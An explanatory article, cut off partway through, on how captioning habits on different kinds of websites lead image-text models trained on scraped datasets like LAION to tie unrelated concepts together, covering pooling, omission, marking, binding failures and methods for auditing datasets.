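# How captioning habits in scraped image datasets tie unrelated concepts together

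## Where scraped captions come from and how different sites write them

Image-text models are AI systems that connect pictures with words. Some sort or search pictures by a written label, and others, called text-to-image models, produce a picture from a written prompt. Developers train both kinds on hundreds of millions or billions of images, each with a caption that a program copied from a web page. Shopkeepers, picture editors, hobbyists and pornographers wrote those captions for their own readers, and the same word can mean different things on different kinds of sites.

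The word "baby", for example, means a human infant in a news caption but may well mean somebody's dog on Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-run boards called subreddits. In *RedCaps*, Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) gathered 12 million captioned pictures from 350 subreddits and found that "guy", "baby" and "boy" frequently appear with pictures of pets. They had removed pictures in which a detector found a human face, so their data cannot show how often Reddit users apply "baby" to pets rather than children. Readers of a pet subreddit know what the writer meant, but a model that receives only the picture and caption learns to associate "baby" with animals as well as human infants.

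Concept entanglement is a learned link between two concepts that is so strong that asking a model for one also brings in the other. Some links do little harm, such as one that adds a puppy to a picture of a nursery, but the same process can tie an age word to sexual content or a nationality to poverty. These links often come from a caption convention, which is a habit shared by one kind of site about what captions mention, what they leave out and what they call things.

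### Alt text and why people write it

Most scraped captions are alt text, which is text attached to an image in the page's code, inside the tag that places the image. Most visitors never see it. Screen-reader software reads it aloud to blind people, browsers show it when the image fails to load, and search engines can use it to index the image without analysing the image itself. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the web's technical standards, offers site owners a decision tree for writing alt text, with separate categories for informative, decorative, functional and complex images.

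Few site owners follow the advice on alt text. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an early audit of web-scraped image data, calls the web's alt text a "vast wasteland" and cites coverage of only about 50 percent even on reputable, busy sites. Other estimates differ, mainly because they cover different pages. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1 percent of home-page images had no alt text and 10.9 percent of the rest had useless alt text such as "blank". Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, put the share of images with alt text across the whole web at under 40 percent, presumably because home pages get more care than a site's other pages.

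A dataset of alt text over-represents people who had a reason to write it, often a commercial one. For the Knowing Machines research project, Buschek and Thorp counted how many image-caption pairs in the dataset LAION-5B came from particular sites. Pinterest, where users save pictures to collections, supplied nearly 155 million, about one pair in forty. Pinterest builds the visible captions on its pages from alt text, so its users learned to write it before saving a picture. Shopify, which hosts online shops, supplied 140 million, and sellers there often write alt text to improve their Google ranking. SlidePlayer, which hosts PowerPoint presentations, supplied 72 million and seems to fill in alt text automatically with the words on each slide.

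Buschek and Thorp conclude from this that LAION-5B holds less about how people see the world than about how search engines do. The three sites make up only about 6 percent of the dataset, so the conclusion goes well beyond what they counted. But Hong and colleagues found a compatible pattern in CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion pairs from the same web archive. They ran a commercial website classifier over the sources of some 400,000 pairs, and shops were among the most common categories, along with image-hosting servers and personal blogs.

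### Building LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets of image links with their alt text. It released LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022. The English part of LAION-5B is called LAION-2B. The links and text come from Common Crawl, another non-profit, which copies a large part of the public web about once a month, around 3 billion pages each time. LAION's software extracted the image tags that had alt text from the code of these pages, identified the text's likely language and downloaded the images. It then removed duplicates and any pair whose text was under five characters or whose image was under 5 kilobytes.

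LAION then ran every remaining pair through CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP represents each text or image as an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar things lie close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how nearly they point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for all other text. That filter kept 5.85 billion of about 50 billion candidate pairs.

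Accounts differ on how LAION chose the later cut-offs. Beaumont (2022) writes in *LAION-5B*, the organisation's own announcement, that people chose them by inspecting results. Buschek and Thorp say that LAION trained a model on samples and compared it against standard test sets. They found that 16 percent of all pairs score within 0.01 of the lower limit, so raising the cut-off by that much would have removed 937 million pairs. Only 22,645 images score above 0.5, and the highest scorers are mostly pictures of writing whose alt text repeats the writing, so a high score does not prove that a description is good. Hong and colleagues found that the filter also drops material about some groups of people more often than others.

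LAION left the text of its captions unedited, so names, dates, brand names and stock phrases remain. By contrast, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) at Google filtered and rewrote the captions for *Conceptual Captions*. Starting from over 5 billion images, they discarded alt text that lacked a noun or a preposition, cut phrases such as "stock photo", and replaced names with the kind of thing named. A caption about Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville became "actors attend the premiere at festival". They kept 0.2 percent of the candidates. This process removed many habits of individual sites, but it left a dataset less than a thousandth the size of LAION-5B.

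### What the models learn from the pairs

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on batches of image-text pairs. For a batch of 1,000 pairs, the networks produce 1,000 image embeddings and 1,000 text embeddings, and the training program compares every image with every text. It then adjusts both networks so that the 1,000 true pairs score higher relative to the 999,000 mismatches. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a collection of about 400 million pairs, which it never released. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company gathered them by searching for text that matched about 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

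The model learns its embedding of "baby" from the pictures that the word helped to pick out, without ever being given a definition. It also learns from any other wording that helps pick out pictures, including a brand name or "Stock Image" at the end of a caption.

A text-to-image model usually learns by diffusion, the stepwise removal of noise. In training, the program adds random noise to an image and gives the model the noisy image and an embedding of the caption. The model predicts the noise, and the program adjusts the model to reduce its error. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the user's prompt. Schuhmann and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion, an openly published model of this kind, learned from LAION-2B and other subsets of LAION-5B. Its first versions used CLIP's text network to encode the prompt. A quirk in CLIP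 could therefore affect the output through both the choice of training pairs and the encoding of the prompt.

Neither kind of model learns which site a caption came from. Beaumont lists a web address for each pair among the contents of LAION's files, but ordinary training uses only the image and the text. That address points to the image file, which may be on a general hosting server rather than the site whose owner wrote the alt text. Anyone tracing a caption to its origin still has to start from that address.

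A model can keep the conventions of different sites apart if it receives the source of each caption. Desai and colleagues trained a model to write captions, putting the name of the subreddit in front of each training caption. They then gave it a photograph of a pug with different subreddit names. For itapookapicture, the model wrote "itap of my dog", using that board's abbreviation for "I took a picture". For absoluteunits, where people post unusually large things, it wrote "this absolute unit of a pug". Without the label, a model can infer the source only from the picture and the caption, and while "itap" is a clear clue, "baby" on its own is not.

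The source of the training data measurably affects CLIP. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained separate CLIP models on pairs from Flickr, Shutterstock, Reddit, Wikipedia and two general web scrapes, one of them LAION. No source produced the best model on every test. The Shutterstock model did best on sketches, and the Reddit model did best on objects against unfamiliar backgrounds and at odd angles. A model trained on a mix of LAION and Flickr performed between the two single-source models and did not combine their strengths. The experiment tested recognition accuracy, though, and it cannot isolate the effect of captions because the sites differ in their pictures as well as their wording.

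When captions from many sites are pooled, a search for one word can return very different pictures. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by searching LAION's captions for its labels. The pictures found for a single label resembled one another far less than those in ImageNet. Differences between sites are one of several possible causes.

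### Text that replaces a picture and text that accompanies it

Even within one site, the wording depends on what the text is for. In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that had both alt text and a visible caption below the picture. For an image in the article on bananas, the alt text is "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas", while the caption states that Cavendish bananas are the main variety on the world market. Across the collection, the alt text contained more adjectives and common nouns, and its most frequent word pairs included "white shirt" and "dark hair". Caption writers don't need to mention such details because their readers can see the picture. The captions contained more proper names, such as "San Francisco".

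Machine-learning researchers tend to call both alt text and visible captions "captions", which hides the difference. *Characterizing Image Accessibility on Wikipedia across Languages* (2023) describes a third text for Wikipedia's images, a general summary on the file's own page that mixes visible content with facts such as the date. Two datasets built from the same Wikipedia images can therefore have different vocabularies, depending on which text their builders used. The visible caption is the easier choice because it is far more common. Kreiss and colleagues estimate that 91 percent of images on English Wikipedia have one and that only 6 percent have alt text, some of which is just the word "Image".

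Alt text mixes descriptions with other kinds of caption, although it is meant to describe images and Kreiss and colleagues class *Conceptual Captions* as descriptions. For *Clue*, Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020) had two linguistics students label 5,000 captions from that dataset by their relation to the picture, with more than one label allowed. About 65 percent described what the picture shows. A quarter gave information about how, when or where someone took it, and others told a story around the picture or passed judgement on it. These captions had already passed Google's strict filter, so raw alt text is probably even less descriptive. The mix of labels also varied by publisher.

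### Conventions by type of site

**Stock-photo agencies** sell to buyers who do not yet know which picture they want, so a caption has to match whatever a buyer might type. It names the objects and the action, and often the camera angle. Sharma and colleagues give an example that begins "Side view of a British Airways Airbus A319 aircraft" and ends with "Stock Image". In the *Clue* study, captions from Getty Images, a large agency, mostly described what is visible or how the picture was made. The people in stock pictures are usually anonymous models, so the writer gives their age, sex and mood instead of their names, as in "young happy boy swimming in the lake", from a Shutterstock picture. Words that have a special meaning on these sites mostly describe how the picture was produced. "Isolated", for instance, means cut out against a plain background, not lonely. Pairs from stock-photo sites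 pass the CLIP cut-off more often than those from any other category that Hong and colleagues measured, so this style makes up a larger share of the captions after filtering.

**Shops** name the product, its brand and its colour, but have little reason to mention the person wearing it. Buschek and Thorp give the example "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", where "sunnies" are sunglasses and "Dolls" is part of a brand name. Product captions can also include text meant for search engines. Schuhmann and colleagues sampled the 1.27 billion LAION-5B pairs for which software could not determine the language. The pictures often showed products or places, and the captions had a clear meaning but might also include search keywords or product tags.

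Colour words in captions can mislead anyone who studies race. Hong and colleagues planned to count "white" and "black" as words for people in CommonPool, but they read through samples, found that the words overwhelmingly described clothing, and dropped both from the analysis. A keyword count without that reading would have treated descriptions of clothing as descriptions of people.

**News agencies** write for readers who can see the picture and want to know who, where and when, so their captions nearly always include names, places and dates. According to a study that Kreiss and colleagues cite, proper nouns make up 20 percent of the captions in *New York Times* articles and are absent from MS-COCO, a dataset for which paid workers described pictures without any context. News captions usually don't mention what a named person looks like or wears. The label "File photo" matters for training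 because it means the picture does not show the event in the story.

An agency-style caption in *Conceptual Captions* describes "a Pakistani worker" clearing debris in Balakot, Pakistan, in November 2005, a month after an earthquake destroyed the town. The nationality looks like a case of marking, which means naming an attribute such as gender or race only when it departs from what the writer takes to be the default. A newspaper in Lahore would have had little reason to include the word. News photographers also go where something has gone wrong, so a nationality word in agency captions is likely to appear with rubble more often than the country's daily life would justify. This one caption illustrates the habit but can't show how common it is. News publishers also write captions differently from one another. Alikhani and colleagues found that captions from the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper,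 mostly told a story and that few described an action.

Captions on **personal and social pages** tie the picture to its owner. "This is my" and "one of my" are among the five most frequent three-word sequences in *RedCaps*. These captions characteristically leave out something visible because the writer finds it obvious. One caption on the board for Shiba Inu dogs is just "mlem!", internet slang for a dog's protruding tongue. Readers already know the breed from the board's name, but a scraper that takes only the caption loses it. Flickr titles are much the same. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) contrasts the uniform descriptions in MS-COCO with Flickr text, which varies widely and often adds to the picture without describing it.

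Some Reddit boards for attractive photographs have the misleading suffix "porn" in their names. Cityporn, earthporn and foodporn show cities, landscapes and meals, and the suffix is a joke that means "beautiful". If the board's name appeared with the picture in training data, a model would be trained on an explicit word paired with a mountain lake. The work of Desai and colleagues is good evidence of how Reddit users write, but weaker evidence of what LAION contains, including how often this pairing occurs. They took post titles from boards they had selected to avoid pictures of people, whereas LAION takes alt text from any page.

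**Illustration boards** use tags instead of sentences. On Danbooru, a large archive of anime-style drawings, users choose tags from a shared vocabulary for the artist, series, characters, hair, clothes, pose and background. The tags help people search, so users include details that other writers would think too obvious to mention. No grammar links the tags, so when a drawing shows two characters, a reader cannot tell from "red hair" and "blue dress" which character has which. The tag "1girl" means exactly one female character, whether a child or a grown woman. "Solo" means only that nobody else is in the picture. These lists enter a scraped dataset when a board copies its tags into the alt text, but the site counts by Buschek and Thorp and by Hong and colleagues do not establish how common that is.

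**Adult sites** also write captions to be found in search. Their captions typically name acts, bodies and the genre a visitor might look for, and leave out most of what another site would mention, such as the setting or the performer's actual age. Several genre labels are ordinary words elsewhere. For example, "teen" on an adult site is a category nominally for performers aged eighteen or over, while on a library's page it means a reader of thirteen or fifteen.

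Few studies have measured this material directly. Hong and colleagues classified the sites behind roughly 400,000 CommonPool pairs, and 4,104 of those pairs came from sites in the category "not safe for work", which covers nudity and pornography but also violence and extremism. They read these captions and found 211 with sexually explicit text, even though CommonPool's makers had already run a filter against such text. Five of the explicit captions contained words like "teen" and "schoolgirl". Five captions are too few to show how a whole industry writes, but the sample implies that CommonPool as a whole contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million explicit captions. Hong and colleagues consider this a low estimate because they read only English text from sites in that one category. When an age word appears in such captions, a model can learn the word's sexual sense along with its ordinary one.

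## How a captioning habit becomes a learned association

Captioning habits can create an association in a model in three ways. In pooling, a dataset combines captions from sites that use the same word for different things. In omission, captioners don't name a visible feature, so the model ties it to the words the caption does contain. In marking, captioners name an attribute only for the exceptions, so the word on its own comes to mean everyone else.

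### Pooling

Suppose a dataset draws on several kinds of site. Among the images whose captions contain a given word, the share that shows some feature is a weighted average:

P(feature | word) = Σ P(site | word) × P(feature | word, site)

The symbol Σ means the sum of the products over every kind of site. P(site | word) is the fraction of the word's uses that come from one kind of site. P(feature | word, site) is how often the feature appears in the images paired with those uses.

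Suppose a word appears in the captions of 100,000 images. General sites supply 80,000 of them, and 5 percent of those, or 4,000, show a certain feature. Specialist sites supply the other 20,000, and 90 percent of those, or 18,000, show it. In total, 22,000 images, or 22 percent, show the feature. Neither group of sites has that rate, and someone who knew only the general sites would expect 5 percent.

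The weights depend on the word, not on the size of the sites. Specialist sites that supply 1 percent of a dataset's captions can account for a fifth of one word's uses if they use it about 25 times as often as other sites do. Counts of whole sites, such as those Buschek and Thorp made for LAION-5B, therefore don't give the weights for any particular word.

CLIP's training turns such averages into similarity between embeddings. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a word and a feature, it is the logarithm of P(feature | word) divided by P(feature). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that the similarity of two embeddings equals their PMI plus a constant in an idealised model that learns to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. If the feature in the example appears in 2 percent of all images,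 the word makes it 11 times as likely in the pooled data, but only 2.5 times as likely on the general sites alone. The derivation applies to whole images and whole captions, so these ratios indicate only the direction in which a CLIP score should move.

If a text-to-image model reproduced its training data perfectly, the word alone would produce the feature in 22 pictures out of 100. In practice, the rate may well be higher because of a technique called guidance. At each step, the software predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then multiplies the difference between the two predictions. This can exaggerate any feature that is more common with the word than without it.

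The other words in the prompt also change the weights, so a word can make a feature more likely simply because it is typical of the sites where the feature is common. Suppose the user adds a second word that is ten times as common in the specialist sites' captions as in the other sites', and that is unrelated to the feature within either kind of site. The specialist sites' share of the matching captions rises from 20 to 71 percent, and the expected rate of the feature rises from 22 to 66 percent.

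Two senses of a word can also appear together in a single picture. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, studied prompts such as "a baseball bat inside a spooky cave", for which Stable Diffusion sometimes drew both the club and the animal. An image generator doesn't have to choose one sense, as a translation program does when it picks a word. They found that CLIP's text network encodes an ambiguous word roughly as the sum of its meanings. To test this, they averaged the encodings of two unrelated words and generated 30 pictures for each pair. Among pairs for which the method worked, both objects appeared in 41.5 percent of the pictures. Combining "cat" with "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead. They could also remove one sense of "bat" from the encoding and get the other, so the two senses remain at least partly separate inside the model.

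### Omission

Caption writers often leave out the typical features of a thing. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, give the example of a yellow scooter, which people call yellow, and a bunch of yellow bananas, which they just call bananas. They split the chance that a caption mentions something into two questions, whether it is in the image and whether it is worth saying:

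P(mentioned | image) = P(mentioned | present, image) × P(present | image) + P(mentioned | absent, image) × P(absent | image)

A model trained directly on captions learns only when people say "yellow", which is different from learning when something is yellow. The gap can be large even for objects. In MS-COCO, caption writers mentioned the most neglected object only about half as often as it appeared.

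Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, trace the habit to the rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975, such as giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of LAION-2B captions state where one thing is in relation to another, while 3.2 percent contain the word "black". They compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on up to 2 billion image-caption pairs, and found that neither larger models nor more data improved performance on spatial relations. When paid writers captioned 100 photographs under MS-COCO's instructions, 2 percent of the captions said what was absent from the scene, compared with 52 percent under instructions that asked for this information.

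These omissions also affect how researchers measure associations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) calculates PMI for pairs of concepts in LAION-400M, using captions as a proxy for what the images show. This method would understate the link between bananas and yellow because captions rarely include both words.

A feature that the caption doesn't name still affects training. If a picture of a red strawberry is captioned only "strawberry", a diffusion model makes smaller errors when it predicts red. Because the caption has no colour word, the model associates red with "strawberry".

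#### The masked-colour experiment

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) produced this effect deliberately in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They generated about 1,000 pictures each of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, all 32 by 32 pixels, with the shapes in varying positions and sizes. The captions were short lists of numbers that encoded shape and colour. The training data included no blue triangles, but a model that had learned colour and shape separately could combine them to draw one.

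The researchers then hid the entry for "red" in a growing share of the red-triangle captions, from none to all. They trained diffusion models at each level and prompted them for a blue triangle. A separate classifier identified the shape and colour in each generated image. The kinds of training pictures stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the captions.

A model trained on complete captions drew the blue triangle correctly. As more of the red-triangle captions omitted the colour, models took longer to reach 80 percent accuracy, and the triangle they drew shifted from blue to purple. When all the red-triangle captions omitted the colour, the model drew a red triangle even though the prompt asked for a blue one.

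Park and colleagues describe the drift with a small equation. Let z₁ be the colour of the output, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and let z₂ be its shape, with 1 for a triangle. Training moves the output in the direction that most quickly reduces

L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

Here α is the percentage of red-triangle captions with the colour masked, and s is a constant set to 0.01. L reaches zero when z₁ = 1 − sα and z₂ = 1. The output settles on a blue triangle when α is 0, on a colour halfway between blue and red when α is 50, and on a red triangle when α is 100. The equation is built on the assumption that the target colour shifts in proportion to the masking, so it describes the drift but doesn't explain why it happens.

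In a real-world parallel, PixArt-α, a text-to-image model from 2023, produced a red strawberry when prompted for a "yellow strawberry". Strawberries are red in nearly all photographs and captions seldom mention the colour, which fits the experiment. But this example is only an illustration, because nobody retrained PixArt-α with the colour added to its captions.

Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic about colours. They left colours out of their study because "black" looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, and models can combine a familiar colour with a familiar object even when the pair is rare in captions. The masked-colour experiment shows that this can fail even when models have learned a colour well, as its models had learned "blue" from circles. But those models learned only two shapes and two colours. LAION pairs each colour word with thousands of different objects, which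 should make it easier for a model to learn colour separately from the object. Omission is probably more dangerous for attributes that look different from one object to the next, or that captions rarely name at all.

#### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A model can fail to draw a blue triangle and still have learned to separate colour from shape. Park and colleagues tested this by over-prompting, or giving the model a more extreme value than any in its training data. If the ordinary code for blue was 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue, they might enter 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. With half of the red-triangle captions masked, over-prompting produced correct blue triangles after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

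The researchers found something similar with photographs of celebrities. They trained a model on men with and without hats and on women without hats, then asked it for a woman with a hat. Ordinary prompts never produced one within 2 million training steps, but adjusting the model's internal representation of the prompt did. The captions in this test were complete, so a model can have this kind of hidden ability even when its captions omit nothing.

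A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has completely fused two concepts. However, the over-prompting test on masked captions covered only 50 percent masking, so it doesn't show that the ability remains when captions never name the colour. Park and colleagues also caution that most of their evidence comes from artificial pictures with very simple concepts.

### Marking

If captions mention gender more often for women than for men, the word "surgeon" on its own can become skewed toward men even when the pictures are balanced. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 captioned photographs of surgeons, half of them men and half women. The captions include "male" for 10 of the men and "female" for 200 of the women. That leaves 790 captions that say "surgeon" with no gender word, and 490 of them, or 62 percent, accompany pictures of men.

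More generally, let p be the default group's share of all the images for a word. Writers name the group in a fraction a of the default cases and a fraction b of the others. The default group's share of the bare captions is then

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

This is larger than p whenever b is larger than a. The surgeon figures are invented, and measured rates for occupations come later, with the tests of whether captions caused a model's bias. An auditor who counted all captions containing "surgeon" would find equal numbers of men and women and miss the skew, so the audit has to include a separate count of the bare captions.

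How much skew a model learns depends on its text encoder, which turns the prompt into embeddings. If the encoder represents "female surgeon" as quite distinct from "surgeon", the model learns what "surgeon" means mainly from captions that use the word without specifying gender. If the encoder treats a caption as a loose collection of words, captions that say "female surgeon" also shape the meaning of "surgeon", which reduces the skew.

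Caption writers differ in what they treat as the default. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, German and Dutch descriptions of 1,014 photographs, with five descriptions per photograph in each language. Writers in all three languages often called people "black" or "Asian". The Dutch and German writers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with another person in the same picture, and the English writers did the same with five exceptions. In an earlier study cited in the paper, English speakers described a woman taking a photograph as "Asian", while Chinese speakers described her as "middle-aged". Japanese writers captioning mostly Western photographs used "foreign" so often that the organisers told them to stop.

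These were paid workers describing strangers' photographs, and van Miltenburg and colleagues note that some may have mentioned ethnicity because they had to write something about a dull picture. Others were responding to traditional dress. People who write alt text for their own sites don't have to find something to say about a stranger's dull picture, so the rates in scraped data could be quite different. However, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports a pattern in the same direction for CLIP, which scores "a photo of a person" higher than a caption naming the person's race more often when the face is white than when it is Black or Asian.

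A default in a finished product need not come from the captions of its training images. Some image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image, so testing the product tests both models together. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats the rewriter's output for a prompt that names no country as the unmarked default, and measures how much more detail the rewriter adds when the prompt names a cultural setting.

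### Words that control parts of the picture they do not name

Attention maps show which parts of a picture a word affects. At each denoising step, an image generator scores every patch of the picture against every word in the prompt, and words with higher scores have more influence on that patch. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up these scores over all the steps and layers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 to make a heat map for each word.

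*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) used such maps to study things that appear in pictures although the prompt didn't mention them. In a picture of "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced both the wolf's mouth and an unrequested moon. "Dragon" influenced flames. In a picture of "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" had more influence there, and the woman held a pen.

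The same researchers also ran an experiment that gives stronger evidence than the maps, because in it they changed the words of the prompt. They first asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, and got a night scene with a moon. They then replaced "wolf" with "dog" and "bat" with "bird" for the early denoising steps, which set the layout of the scene, and switched back to the original prompt afterwards. This produced a wolf and a bat in daylight. The animal words had evidently caused the night setting during those early steps.

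Adjectives can affect objects they don't describe in the same way. Tang and colleagues started with the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed only the shovel's adjective while keeping the layout fixed. The shed was no longer clean with "rusty", turned grey with "metallic", and became wooden with "wooden".

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt with "jockey" and "racetrack" can produce a horse even if it never mentions one, since captions about horses share those words. In Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP to encode prompts, the text embeddings of nine out of ten concepts overlapped with those of related concepts. In FLUX, a newer generator that uses a language model called T5, the researchers found no measurable overlap for any of five concepts, yet erasing a concept still damaged related ones. The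 entanglement can evidently arise in the part of the model that generates the image, so replacing CLIP with a better text encoder may not remove it.

None of this shows that captions caused the links. For example, a duck usually appears on water in generated pictures, which Huberman and colleagues attribute to how often objects and settings appear together in the training data. The cause could be captions that leave out the water or a shortage of photographs of ducks on land.

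### Telling caption effects from image imbalance and binding failures

Image imbalance means that most of the pictures show one combination, regardless of their captions. It often works together with omission. In the masked-colour experiment, every training triangle was red, yet the model drew a blue triangle when trained on complete captions. The imbalance created the correlation between red and triangles, and masking removed the colour word that had let the model separate them. Better captions can therefore help even when more varied pictures aren't available. They won't change what the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify a colour, because it has seen only red triangles.

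A binding failure is a different error, in which the model produces the requested attributes but puts them on the wrong objects. Asked for a red chair and a blue cup, it might draw a blue chair and a red cup. In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) trace part of the problem to the way Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 positions with filler, which also carries information about the prompt. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the maps for the two nouns were separate, but those for the filler mixed the two objects, which lets a colour meant for one appear on the other. Binding is still a problem in more recent models, and *TIE* (2026) proposes a correction for Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5.

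CLIP makes a similar mistake when it interprets images. In one example from *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022), CLIP gave a banana's colour as black in an image that also contained black-and-white portraits. The paper attributes about half of a sample of 100 colour errors to this kind of confusion.

A prompt with a single object helps to distinguish binding from entanglement. If a model draws a "blue apple" as red, the colour can't have come from another object in the prompt, so it must come from the model's association of red with apples. The table shows how each cause should look in its simplest form.

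| Cause | In the training pairs | In the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | The word goes with the feature on some kinds of site but not on others | The bare word brings in the feature part of the time, and words typical of one kind of site change the rate |
| Omission | Nearly all the word's images show the feature, but few captions name it | The feature persists, wholly or partly, when the prompt asks for an alternative |
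| Marking | The default group is more common with the bare word than among all the word's images | The bare word gives the default group, but naming another group works |
| Image imbalance | Most of the word's images show the feature, and captions name it | The bare word gives the feature, but asking for an alternative usually works |
| Binding failure | No special link between the noun and the attribute | Attributes move between objects, and the error disappears when the prompt has only one |

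Marking and image imbalance look alike in the output, so an auditor can tell them apart only by examining the training pairs. For the surgeons, the auditor would compare the share of men in pictures with bare captions to their share in all pictures of surgeons. If the shares are equal, marking has not added to the imbalance in the pictures.

Even counts from a very large dataset can leave the cause of a bias unclear. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of people throughout that dataset, then counted how often men and women appear in images whose captions contain particular words. A simple linear fit on those counts predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that the bias follows the data, but each count reflects both who is in the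 pictures and how people caption them. Separating the two requires a comparison like the masked-colour experiment, which keeps the kinds of picture the same and changes only the words.

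## Auditing a dataset: counting what words appear with

A dataset audit measures co-occurrence, or how often a word in the captions appears with a particular feature in the paired images. The auditor chooses terms, retrieves the captions that contain them, labels what the images show and compares the counts with a baseline. The auditor then splits the counts by source site, to see whether one kind of site accounts for the association, and checks a sample by hand. Each step can hide a real association or produce a false one.

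### Choosing the terms

Words with more than one meaning cause a lot of trouble. To study crime words in LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues expanded an existing list and dropped words such as "insane" that do not clearly refer to crime. Their final list of 63 words still includes "battery", "poaching" and "warrant". On a shop's page, "battery" usually means a power cell. The audit excludes most such pictures because it counts only images that show people, but an advertisement showing a man with a cordless drill would still count as a man next to a crime word if its caption mentioned the battery.

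Hong and colleagues took their identity words from an earlier audit of a text dataset so they could compare the results. The list covers gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but it has no age words or slang. An auditor interested in either would need a new list, preferably written after reading captions from sites where those words are common.

Researchers can also look for associations without a word list. Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person it could find in LAION-400M's images. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an embedding down into recurring patterns, and matched the patterns to 2,392 topic labels. Firearms and the military were among the top topics for Middle Eastern men, while pregnancy and flowers were among those for White women. This method can find links that nobody thought to look for, but it also finds coincidental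 ones, such as "Java (programming language)", which scored high for Southeast Asian people because of the Indonesian island. And since a model wrote the descriptions, the topics come from what the pictures show, not from how websites caption them.

### Retrieving the captions

The 2021 audit *Multimodal datasets* began with a public search page for LAION-400M, which returned the images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to the query's. Queries such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) returned pictures from pornographic sites. These results showed that the pictures were in the dataset, but not how common they were. Because the search relied on CLIP, the model's own associations could also have linked the pictures to those words.

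The researchers searched all 414 million captions for three words. They then checked whether each matching caption, or the image's web address, also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult".

| Word | Captions with the word | Share that also had one of the seven terms | Share of those whose image LAION flagged as unlikely to be explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
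| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |

LAION had used CLIP to flag explicit images, and the audit treats the mismatch in the last column as a sign that the flag is unreliable. But the word check could also be wrong, and the counts alone don't show which one is. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and if the check matched letters inside longer words, it counted every caption with "photo" in it as containing "hot".

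String matching can also miss most of the captions it is meant to find. For *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,000 LAION captions by hand with the country each one referred to. Matching the text against place names gave a precision (the share of retrieved captions that are correct) of 0.90 but a recall (the share of correct captions that are retrieved) of only 0.28. A language model that also received likely matches from a place-name database reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93. On Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, string matching instead had low precision (0.13) and high recall (0.81). Place names are difficult to match because "Buffalo" is also an animal and there is a Cambridge in both Britain and the United States.

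Searching captions can't recover information they leave out. Basu and colleagues studied captions for 20 common things in Re-LAION, a 2024 re-release of LAION-5B that removed known links to child sexual abuse material. They couldn't assign a country to 55 percent of the English captions. The share was 20 percent for flags and 83 percent for kitchens. An audit of kitchens by country therefore covers only about a sixth of them, and these may well be kitchens that the caption writer found foreign or wanted to rent to tourists.

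#### The Hate Content Rate

When the auditor is interested in a type of language rather than particular words, a text classifier can replace the word list. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, used one to compare LAION-400M with LAION-2B. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. A program called pysentimiento gave each caption three probabilities, for being hateful, aimed at a specific group, and aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a threshold t:

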